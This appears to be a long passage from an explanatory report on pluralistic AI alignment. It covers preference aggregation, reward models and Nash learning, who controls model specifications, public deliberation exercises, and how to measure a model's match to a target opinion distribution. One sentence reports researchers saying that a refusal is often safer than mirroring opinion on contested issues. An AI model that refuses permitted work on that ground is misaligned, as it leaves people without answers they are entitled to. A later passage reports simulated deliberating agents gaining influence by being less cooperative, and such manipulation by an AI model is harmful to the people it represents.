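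A developer could instead score how well each answer serves each person, then use a welfare function to combine everyone's scores into one number. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that scores 2 for everyone with one that scores 3 for half the population and 1 for the other half. Both average 2. Multiplying the two halves' scores favors the first answer, 4 to 3, and so does considering only the worst-off group. But considering only the worst-off can mean giving up large benefits for most people. For example, an answer that scores 2 for everyone would be chosen over one that scores 9 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest.

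These rules also require information that developers often lack. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that methods for protecting the worst-off group generally assume the developer knows who belongs to which group. Developers may also not know how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person compares two answers once and the result is 50/50, the whole population might be indifferent or bitterly divided, and a developer applying a rule that favors equality needs to know which. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell, under some assumptions about how people choose.

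Another approach is to write a new answer that everyone can accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the one with the best predicted rankings overall. Members then criticize it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Consensus statements suit a group that has to agree on one policy, but they are less suitable for a user who wants to know what people think, because they may leave out whatever people disagree about.

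### Equal approval for political answers

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard for answers to political questions that doesn't require agreement. Under "maximum equal approval", the same percentage of people on each side would say that a good answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage would be as high as possible. Stray compares the standard to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, with a survey added to measure success.

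Suppose 90% of A's supporters, 80% of B's and 40% of C's approve of one answer to the car-free streets question, while 70% of each group approve of a second. Overall, 77% of residents approve of the first answer, but Stray's standard selects the second. Once the sides are identified, their sizes no longer matter, so C's supporters have as much say as A's.

Stray rejects the simpler goal of a model that never changes anyone's political views. A developer could train for this by penalizing any shift in how users intend to vote, but the model would then have an incentive to stop people from changing their minds even for good reasons, perhaps by hiding information or lying.

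Equal approval works poorly when a small faction is very hard to satisfy. If at most 10% of that faction would call any answer fair, then requiring equal percentages, taken literally, favors an answer that 10% of every side approves over one that 90% of every other side approves. Someone also has to decide which factions count as sides. Stray concedes that the method won't always give an ideal result and offers it as a default. For a user who asks a political question once, it still seems a much better target than a proportional draw, because it is based on how people rate the one answer that the user will see.

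### When majorities go in a circle

Head-to-head votes found the square, but sometimes no option wins them all. Suppose the square is not available and the three groups rank the other uses as follows:

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Park | Playground | Market |
| 35% | Playground | Market | Park |
| 25% | Market | Park | Playground |

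Residents prefer the park to the playground by 65 to 35, the playground to the market by 75 to 25, and the market to the park by 60 to 40. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences go in a circle, so whichever use the city picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

A reward model can't represent a cycle in people's preferences, because it gives each answer a single score and the top-scoring answer can't lose to any other. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind. It also proves that, under a probabilistic model of how people rank answers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. This is less worrying for a short list of policies, and Brandt cites strong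 evidence that most real elections have an option that beats all the others.

Nash learning from human feedback is a training method that can handle cycles in people's preferences. It replaces the single score with a contest in which two models each produce an answer and the answer people prefer wins. The solution is a set of probabilities over answers that no rival can beat more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that this solution is the same as the one given by maximal lotteries, a voting method from the 1960s.

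For the empty lot, the solution is to answer "park" 50% of the time, "playground" 20% and "market" 30%. Against a rival that always answers "park", the model's chance of winning, with ties counted as half, is

$$0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.35 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.50$$

The result is also 0.50 against a rival that always answers "playground" or always answers "market". Any fixed answer would do worse, because a majority would prefer some rival's answer.

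Liu and colleagues prove that the solution is random exactly when no answer beats all the others by majority. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the probabilities do not follow people's first choices. The playground is the favorite of 35% of residents but has a 20% chance of being chosen, while the market is the favorite of 25% and has a 30% chance. If one answer beats all the others, even by 51 to 49, the model always gives that answer. Nash learning therefore works well for finding a compromise like the square but poorly for matching the range of preferences in a population.

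### Several reward models in place of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep reward models but use several, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] = p^*(x,y_1,y_2)$$

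Here α_j is the weight of reward model j, and r_j(x, y) is the score it gives answer y to request x. The bracketed term is 1 if that model scores y₁ higher than y₂ and 0 otherwise, and p* is the share of people who prefer y₁. Three reward models with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, one for each group's ranking, would reproduce all the votes on the empty lot, including the cycle. The developer can then train one language model on each reward model. For a distributional target, the developer can pick among these language models at random, using the weights as probabilities.

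The method needs no information about who the raters are or which groups they belong to. Halpern and colleagues also prove several guarantees:

- **Size.** A small set is enough. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward models would bring the typical error down to 10 percentage points.
- **Outliers.** The developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, at a limited cost in calibration.
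- **New data.** With enough comparisons, a set that fits the training data well will also fit new requests and new people.

The first guarantee is that a good small set exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single request. As a shortcut, Halpern and colleagues train reward models one at a time, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. They tested this method on four datasets, one of which used scores from other models instead of human ratings. Two to four reward models were often enough to beat the best possible single one, and the gains tapered off at around six.

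They write that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population.

Perfect calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee the right shares of first choices. Suppose half of a city's residents rank the uses in the order park, playground, market, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every head-to-head vote is a 50/50 tie, and nobody's favorite is the playground. In a second city, half rank them in the order playground, park, market, and the other half rank them in reverse. The playground is now the favorite of half the residents, but every vote is still a tie, so a developer who sees only the votes can't tell the two cities apart.

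### Estimating first choices from comparisons

Comparisons set a ceiling on how many people have a given favorite, though they don't reveal the actual number. Anyone whose favorite is the park must prefer it to every other use, so the park's share of first choices can't exceed its lowest share of the vote in any head-to-head comparison. Kim and colleagues calculate this ceiling for each answer and assign probabilities in proportion to the ceilings.

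In the city with the cycle, the worst results are 40% for the park, 35% for the playground and 25% for the market. They add up to 100%, so the method recovers the first choices exactly. In the two cities where every vote is a tie, each ceiling is 50%, and the method gives each use a third. Those shares are wrong for both cities, but no group's favorite is badly underrepresented, since a use that half the residents like best gets 33% instead of 50%.

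In general, each answer gets at least its true share divided by the sum of the ceilings. In this example the sum is 1.5, so every group gets at least two thirds of its share. The developer can calculate the sum from the comparisons, and so knows how strong the guarantee is in each case. The guarantee can be weak. Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method that relies on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all cases, which is 10% for 20 options.

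Manipulation is also limited. A group that misreports its preferences can raise its favorite at most to halfway between the group's true share and 100%, so a group of 40% could never get above 70%. Random dictatorship would hold it to 40%, but comparisons don't contain enough information to run one.

The method's uncertainty has the useful side effect of favoring compromises. If the square is on the list, its worst result is 60%, against the park, so its ceiling is the highest of the four. It gets a probability of 37.5% although it is nobody's favorite, and the average score rises from 3.45 to about 5.2. Developers who want more of this effect can turn up a setting that shifts probability towards answers with high ceilings, until the model always gives the answer that beats all the others, if there is one. However, Kim and colleagues prove that a method that always picks such a winner can't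 also guarantee every group some fraction of its share.

They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. In its most proportional setting, the worst-served group got 49% of its share, and people preferred the method's picks to a random movie 60% of the time. People preferred the picks from standard reward training and Nash learning to a random movie more often, 78% and 77% of the time, but both gave at least one group none of its share.

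The results for language models are less impressive. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on questions about favorite colors, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated raters. Under their method, the worst-served group got only about 9% of its share, compared with almost nothing under a common training method. In another test, GPT-4.1 supplied preferences between responses in different styles, and the worst-served group got 50% of its share under their method and 38% under the common one. Kim and colleagues call this initial evidence and say that measuring proportionality in language models is still an open problem.

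Kim and colleagues' method infers people's favorite answers from comparisons. It is for cases where asking for a favorite directly is impractical, such as long written responses, which people can compare two at a time but would struggle to rank a dozen at once.

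## Who has the authority to set the target

Every method for turning opinions into a target needs someone with the power to adopt it. Suppose the city puts an assistant built on one of OpenAI's models on its website. When a resident asks about car-free streets, OpenAI, the city and the resident can all shape the answer, and so can any government that regulates them.

### How companies divide control

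OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, sorts instructions by authority. Only OpenAI can write instructions at the top two levels, root and system. Businesses that build on the model come next, then users. Guidelines come last, and context can override them even without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate has implicitly waived the guideline against swearing.

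In the streets example, the city has the role of the business. It could tell the assistant to discuss only transport, and a resident couldn't undo that. OpenAI gives businesses this freedom because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That may be true of shops, but residents have only one city government.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organized it around five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Many changes began as public feedback, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

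Anthropic publishes a comparable document, a constitution for its Claude models, which it calls the final authority on its vision for Claude. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not specify who has to approve changes to it.

Written rules also leave many cases undecided. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested a range of models on 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of them. In scenarios with high disagreement, five OpenAI models were 5 to 13 times as likely to show frequent violations of their own Spec, partly because some of its principles conflict with each other.

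Where the rules don't specify a target, the people who rate responses during training help set it, along with whoever writes their instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* relied on about 40 contractors. It acknowledges that this process aligned the model to those contractors' preferences and the researchers' instructions, not to human values in general.

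### What the companies ask for on contested topics

The 2025 Spec tells the model to take an objective point of view by default and to describe significant views fairly. OpenAI explains that users can override this default only with an explicit instruction, so that the model doesn't drift toward a user's politics based on hints. A resident who explicitly asks for the best case for C (keep current access) can therefore get it.

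OpenAI also promises never to use its background instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity, but the promise covers only its own products. Since a business's instructions outrank a user's, the city could tell its assistant to promote A if OpenAI's separate usage policies allow it, and residents might never see that instruction.

Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on reticence. It compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

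Both companies therefore ask for something close to Overton pluralism by default, with steerable pluralism on request. Neither the 2025 Spec nor Anthropic's constitution specifies how often each view should appear across responses, so a pollster who wants 1,000 simulated residents has to supply the target. The pollster can do so as a business or a user, without asking anyone to change the defaults.

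### How the companies measure even-handedness

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains requests from opposite political sides, such as one to defend each US party's health policy. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether a model had answered both with equal depth and quality. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's results, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

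The test mostly measures steerable pluralism, because it checks whether a model argues equally well for whichever side the user names. Anthropic separately scored how often responses acknowledged opposing views, and those scores were much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 28% for Sonnet 4.5. A low score isn't necessarily a fault when the user asked for a one-sided essay. The pairs also assume two sides, so a model could score 100% on car-free streets by defending A and C equally well without mentioning B (expand with exemptions).

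OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to highly charged. Another model graded the responses for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, amplifying a user's emotional language, covering a contested topic from one side, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* lists the first three and criticizes OpenAI for never defining "bias".

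OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If political topics came up as often as in the US conversations with Claude described earlier (5.75%), the rate among political responses could be as high as 0.17%, which would still be low.

A model that drew its answers 50/30/20 and argued for whichever one it drew would do badly on OpenAI's test. Each response would express an opinion and cover one side, and OpenAI grades responses one at a time. A company that adopted distributional pluralism for its public assistant would therefore have to abandon this kind of test as well as its written rules. (Both sets of figures describe models that newer ones have since replaced.)

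### When governments define neutrality

President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" in July 2025. It set two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

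The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that turned the principles into contract terms. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They had to get documents from vendors, such as usage policies and descriptions of the model, and a way for users to report outputs that broke the principles. The guidance set no passing score for neutrality tests and no proportions for political answers, so in practice it mainly requires disclosure.

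Disclosure is the order's most defensible part. The neutrality principle is harder to defend, because its leading example of bias comes from one side of American politics, and a later president could keep the wording and swap the example. The order's influence also extends beyond its legal scope, since companies sell much the same models to everyone. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicized its even-handedness work as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", and The Decoder took the work as a sign that Anthropic was moving Claude into line with political demands. The timing is consistent with that interpretation but isn't proof of it, because a company with customers in both parties has its own reasons to seem fair.

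Officials can also apply pressure without a neutrality rule. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from four technology companies because chatbots had ranked Trump poorly among recent presidents on antisemitism.

China regulates content directly. Its rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require output to uphold "core socialist values". A technical document from February 2024 set measurable thresholds. Reviewers sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Like a target distribution, these requirements apply to proportions across many responses, but they measure how reliably a model follows one official standard and do not take into account the spread of opinion among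 Chinese people.

Other governments have been less specific. In March 2024 India's IT ministry told platforms that their AI models must not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections, but did not explain how to test for either. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI but has no general definition of political neutrality for chatbots.

### What happened when companies asked the public

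In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for an AI system and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals, using an online platform that groups participants by how they vote. The organizers edited the statements that had support across the groups into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's.

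Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias than the other model across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

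The method could not have produced a distributional target, because it selected rules that participants agreed on. If half the participants had wanted a rule and half had opposed it, the organizers would have dropped it.

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world in an exercise it called collective alignment. Participants ranked possible responses to sensitive requests, and OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. The public's influence was real but indirect, because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to adopt, and its models reflect those changes only as far as training succeeds.

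*What are human values* (2024) tried to elicit values that lie deeper than opinions. A representative sample of 500 Americans described what they would want a model to attend to in difficult situations, and judged which of these values were wiser than others. The result is a "moral graph" that a developer could use as a target. The paper says any such target should be legitimate and auditable, so that people can check how their contributions led to the model's behavior.

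### Letting agents deliberate for people

All of these exercises take people's time, which limits how many questions they can cover. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this limit, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents.

The main experiment had 746 participants, recruited to resemble the US population. Each person divided an AI safety budget among four priorities in three ways, each on a different topic. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent took the person's place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a 1 to 10 scale was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for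 the single system.

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% matches their satisfaction questionnaire, but on the 1-to-10 ratings the agents closed 0.8 of a 1.5-point gap, or 53%. People were evenly split on whether they would prefer an agent to a discussion with other humans, but nobody tried the human discussion, because all the other participants were simulated. The budgets did not change any model or policy.

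The simulations they ran beforehand are more worrying. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing invented people, an agent had more influence on the final budget if it was instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. None of these factors depends on how many people hold a view or how good their reasons are. Once participants learned which instructions work, they could all use them, and whoever used them best would have the advantage. Eighty percent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

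Agents may also agree too easily. In an earlier set of 1,000 discussions, the agents wrote policy statements with no budget to divide, and every discussion ended in agreement at the earliest possible round, so Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets. A city that used such agents to decide on car-free streets could conclude that its residents had no serious disagreement.

### Choosing values and having the right to choose them

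Suppose a ride-hailing company commissions a flawless survey of the city's residents and gets the 50/30/20 result. It then pays the city's contractor to build that target into the assistant, without telling the council. Residents would have good reason to object, even those who would have chosen the same target.

*Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes first-order choices, about which values to build in and how to define and measure them, from second-order choices, about who has the legitimate authority to make the first-order ones and through what process. The ride-hailing company made its first-order choices well but had no authority to make them. In a talk the same year, Kasirzadeh argued that developers of pluralistic methods always rely on some assumption about legitimacy and usually leave it implicit. The danger is "pluralistic value-washing",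 in which a developer advertises a little diversity of input while keeping control of everything that matters.

*Value pluralism and AI value alignment* divides the problem into criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy (COMAL). In the streets example, a developer would have to decide whether to collect opinions on the policy or on broader principles (criteria), whose opinions to collect (origin), how to word the survey (measurement) and whether to match the shares or look for a compromise (aggregation). Legitimacy concerns what entitles the developer to make these decisions. The paper argues that recent collective and pluralistic projects can fall short of democratic legitimacy even though they draw on more than the developer's own values.

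This criticism largely applies to the exercises above. Participants gave their opinions, but the companies chose the questions, the sample and the method of combining answers, and decided what to do with the result. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) sets a demanding standard, under which the people affected would also have authority over how a problem is framed, how the system is evaluated and revised, and how appeals work. It adds that disclosure does not by itself transfer authority. Publishing a specification is therefore not enough to change who is in charge, though it is useful.

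High satisfaction ratings don't answer the criticism either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as whether people who live under a system accept its authority as justified, and warns that treating a well-aligned system as automatically legitimate "mistakes performance for authorization". One advantage of this definition is that surveys can measure acceptance. But people may accept an arrangement because they don't know who controls it, as residents might with the ride-hailing company's target.

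### Replies to the legitimacy objection

If every choice of values needs a legitimate chooser, then someone has to choose the chooser, and so on without end. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a publicly written constitution for a national AI model, with Denmark as the example. The paper concedes that its proposal faces this problem, because the authority that would legitimate a founding process can't exist before the founding. It concludes that founders should be open about who is designing the process, with what mandate and with what accountability. It also points out that waiting has a drawback, since a country that writes no such constitution gets the norms of whichever company supplies its models.

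This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect authority before a developer does anything, but developers should still seek better authority where it is available. A city council has an elected mandate over the city's streets, so the contractor doesn't need to invent one.

Another response is to set some requirements that no vote can change. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room above it for legitimate trade-offs between values. Accuracy and honesty are strong candidates, because even people who disagree about how streets should be used need to know whether ambulances can enter them. Lawfulness is a weaker candidate, because in China a lawful model has to uphold the government's values.

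Some writers would avoid the need for a common target. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that democratic methods of setting one run into impossibility results from voting theory, and that some pluralistic approaches instead let different stakeholders set their own. Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together despite deep disagreement because they have ways of resolving conflicts, rather than because they share an objective, and that aligning everyone's AI to one set of values may mean that one group imposes its values on others. On this view, procedures for complaint and appeal matter more than finding the right target at the start. Such procedures help less with the defaults, because an assistant has to answer the resident before anyone has complained.

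### Recording disagreement in the rules

Beltoft and colleagues propose letting a constitution record disagreement. A provision is "settled" if deliberation produced agreement, "contested" if it didn't, and "underdetermined" if the writers deliberately left it for later. A contested provision includes a minority version with the same standing as the main one. To qualify, a disagreement must persist after informed discussion, belong to a group rather than only to individuals, and concern values rather than facts.

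Supporters of C who care about access would meet these conditions, but those who support it only because of the ambulance rumor would not, since evidence can settle their dispute. The constitution would leave open how a model acts on a contested provision. The model could present both versions, use the main one by default, or hand the decision to a person.

Beltoft and colleagues tested whether bad actors could take over such a process by simulating 1,000 citizens who propose provisions and a committee of 50 that votes on them. Developers held half the seats, and randomly drawn citizens held the rest. The process counted as robust if harmful provisions made up no more than 10% of the constitution in at least 95% of simulated runs. When bad actors tried to get harmful provisions adopted, the process stayed robust until they exceeded 55% of citizens. When they flooded the committee with false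 claims of disagreement, it stayed robust until they made up 80% of citizens.

These results depend heavily on an assumption that all developers act in good faith. With developers in 75% of the seats, the constitution stayed almost free of harmful provisions however many citizens were malicious. Reversing the assumption reverses the conclusion. Bad committee members in the simulation vote for a harmful provision 95% of the time and honest ones do so 15% of the time by mistake. If the developers were the bad actors and all citizens were honest, a harmful provision would on average get

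$$0.95 \times 37.5 + 0.15 \times 12.5 = 37.5$$

of the 50 votes. The seats that protect the process from citizens would hand it to the company.

### Comparing four arrangements

The hardest case is a general-purpose assistant's default answer to contested questions, because it reaches people who never chose a viewpoint. Developers, users, a public assembly or the state could have the main say over that default.

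| Who decides | Accountability | Protection of minorities | Resistance to capture | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak, since users can leave but not vote | Depends on the company | Weak against owners, large customers and governments | High |
| User | Clear for the user's own settings | Strong for people who know they can ask | Strong, except through the defaults | High |
| Public assembly | Moderate if its decisions bind | Good for sizable groups, poor for tiny ones | Good against outsiders, weaker against organizers | Low |
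| State | Strong where courts and elections work | Depends on constitutional rights | Weak against the government of the day | High for disclosure, low for content |

Developers can act fast and know their models best. They can also put their reasons in writing, and OpenAI and Anthropic do so in more detail than any government has. But residents who dislike the result can only complain or switch to another company, and they can't switch if it's the city's own assistant.

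Letting users choose the target protects people with minority views well. A supporter of C can get C's best arguments no matter how few people agree, and nobody can take control of millions of separate choices at once. But many users never change the default, so someone else still has to choose it. User choice also gives no say to people outside the conversation who are affected by the answer, such as a shopkeeper whose customers all ask the assistant how to vote.

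An assembly drawn at random can give the public real authority without an election campaign, but its size seriously limits which views it includes. In an assembly of 50, C's supporters would have about ten seats, but a view held by 1% of residents would have a 61% chance of going unrepresented (0.99⁵⁰). Members could correct for this by hearing from small groups and recording dissent. The organizers would still have a lot of power because they set the agenda.

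The assembly would also be slow. Even with no bad actors, Beltoft and colleagues' simulated committee ended its runs with an average backlog of 465 items, and only 77% of the acceptable proposals made it into the constitution. An assembly therefore couldn't set a target for every contested question. It could instead decide general rules for developers to apply, such as how much support a view needs before an assistant should mention it.

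In a democracy, the state has the best claim to set the target, and it can compel companies to comply. It also has the strongest motive to interfere, because the assistant will answer questions about the government. The danger of interference is much greater with rules about what a model may conclude than with rules about disclosure. A law requiring companies to publish their specifications, their test results and any political instructions from business customers would help critics of every party.

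No single arrangement does well on all four criteria, so dividing authority looks better than giving it all to one party. The state could require disclosure and protect basic rights, an assembly could set the general rules for defaults, developers could apply those rules and publish reasons for any departure, and users could ask for any reasonable perspective. Such an assembly hardly exists yet. Companies have consulted the public, but non-binding consultation leaves the decision with the developer. An assembly would need the power to make a company either change its defaults or explain publicly why it refused.

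Setting a target for a simulated population requires much less of this procedure. The pollster can choose the target alone, as long as anyone who reads the results can see where the percentages came from.

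## Measuring how closely a model matches its target

A pollster who has chosen the 50/30/20 split on car-free streets as a target still has to find out whether a model matches it. The check has five steps:

1. Fix the exact prompt and the answer options.
2. Obtain the model's distribution over those options.
3. Calculate how far that distribution is from the target.
4. Subtract the distance that chance alone would produce.
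5. Repeat the comparison for each group that the target covers.

Small measurement choices can make the same model look close to its target or far from it.

### Fixing the prompt

The order of the answer options can greatly affect the results. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested several kinds of prompt changes across four models and six datasets, and found that changing the option order caused the most instability. Consistency averaged 0.485 on objective questions and 0.328 on questions about beliefs and values. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how far models' agreement shifted when they were trained on different mixtures of opinionated text. In most cases, reversing the order of the options reversed the direction of the measured shift.

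*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reports much smaller effects. Reversing the options changed the models' average scores by about 0.03, and scores on multiple-choice questions correlated at 0.93 between the two orders. This may be compatible with the larger effects, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged over many questions. The pollster can't rely on this cancellation, because a target distribution applies to one question at a time.

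The usual remedy is to vary the order. Three options have six possible orders, and the pollster can run each equally often. But pooling the runs can hide the problem. A model that always picks the first option has a TV distance of 0.5 from the target when A is listed first. Over all six orders, it gives each answer a third of the time and its TV distance falls to 0.17, although it still ignores the content of the options. The pollster should report the result for each order as well as the pooled result.

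The main test should also use the wording that the residents saw. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that simulated respondents' answers vary systematically between prompts that mean the same thing, as people's answers do. Paraphrases are a useful extra check, but the original target doesn't apply to a paraphrase that would have changed the residents' answers.

Temperature also changes the result. A model that matches the target exactly at temperature 1 would give 65.8% A, 23.7% B and 10.5% C at temperature 0.5, for a TV of 0.16. At temperature 0 it would always give A. The pollster should measure at the temperature the simulation will use.

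Some runs produce no usable answer because the model refuses, hedges or ignores the format. Arabi and colleagues count such responses as errors in training, but exclude them from evaluation and report their rate separately. Readers need that rate to interpret the score. If a model refuses in 40% of runs and splits the rest 50/30/20, matching the target, its TV is 0 when the pollster ignores the refusals and 0.4 when the pollster counts them as a fourth answer.

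### Three ways to read a model

The quickest way to get the model's distribution is to read the probabilities of the first answer token. The pollster labels the options A, B and C, asks for a single letter and records the probability of each. One call gives exact figures with no sampling noise. But some providers show only the 20 most likely tokens, and a model may begin with "My answer is" instead of a letter. If the model reasons before answering, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning it produced in that run.

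Running a model repeatedly shows the answers a simulation would get from it. This works with any model and answers of any length, but it takes hundreds of calls and leaves some sampling noise.

The pollster can also ask the model to state what percentage of residents would give each answer. This again takes one call, but it measures what the model reports about people, which may differ from how it answers when playing one.

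| Reading | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | The model's probabilities for a one-letter answer | Fails if the answer doesn't start with the letter |
| Repeated runs | The answers that a simulation would get | Cost and sampling noise |
| Stated percentages | The model's estimate of how people answer | May not match the model's own answers |

The benchmark from Meister and colleagues also covers first-token probabilities. It uses questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and a new set in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books.

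First-token probabilities matched real groups' answers least closely. For GPT-4, their average total variation distance (TV) from those answers was 0.550, worse than the 0.363 from treating all answers as equally common. The average was 0.278 when GPT-4 simulated 30 answers and 0.229 when it stated percentages.

Meister and colleagues also had people estimate the percentages on two of the three datasets. The participants' average TV was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same data. Outperforming people is a weak standard here, since people are poor at predicting the views of their political opponents.

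Later work has mostly confirmed this ranking. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) collected 32 million simulated answers to political surveys from ten open models, using eight methods. Asking models to state percentages consistently gave the best match to subgroups' distributions. First-token methods were often unstable. Among the largest models, agreement (1 is perfect) between answers on different versions of the answer scale, including reversed ones, was 0.27 for the most common first-token method and 0.74 when the model had to choose an option in a fixed format. Letting the model reason first did not consistently help.

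In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the percentages GPT-4o stated had an average total variation distance of 0.22 from Pew results, while the answers of 100 simulated people had a distance of 0.46. Giving the simulated people the same demographics as Pew's respondents made no significant difference.

However, the percentages a model states are not always accurate. When Arabi and colleagues' small model wrote out the individual probabilities of a distribution, the median total variation (TV) distance between its probabilities and the correct ones was 0.71.

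### Why the reading has to fit the use

In one of the GPT-4o experiments, the model was asked to draw from exactly 50/30/20. Over 200 runs, its answers split about 98/2/1, a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.48 from the target. On five similar targets, the percentages the model stated were always within 0.05 of the correct distribution. A pollster who tested only stated percentages would approve a model that almost never produces a supporter of B or C.

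Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to imitate people from 66 countries and regions on World Values Survey questions. On average, the top answer in the models' stated percentages differed from the top answer in their first-token probabilities on 37% of questions. The stated percentages matched people's answers better overall, though their top answers were about as accurate as those from the first-token probabilities. They matched better because they were only slightly more spread out than people's answers, while the first-token probabilities were far too concentrated.

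Liu and colleagues propose blending the two distributions so that the most likely answer usually agrees with the first-token probabilities. Across six models, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the average TV from people's answers also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. The blend may be a useful estimate of opinion, but it can't replace a count of actual runs because the model does not give answers in the blended proportions.

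Stated percentages are therefore enough for an estimate of public opinion, while simulated residents who each give an answer call for repeated runs. First-token probabilities are best as a quick check on models that answer with a single letter. (The next section explains why stated and sampled distributions differ.)

### Other measures of distance

Total variation (TV) distance is easy to interpret because it is the share of runs whose outcomes would have to change for the model to match its target. Three other common measures are each sensitive to different kinds of error.

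Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than the target itself would:

$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{target}} \,\|\, P_{\text{model}}) = \sum_y P_{\text{target}}(y) \ln \frac{P_{\text{target}}(y)}{P_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

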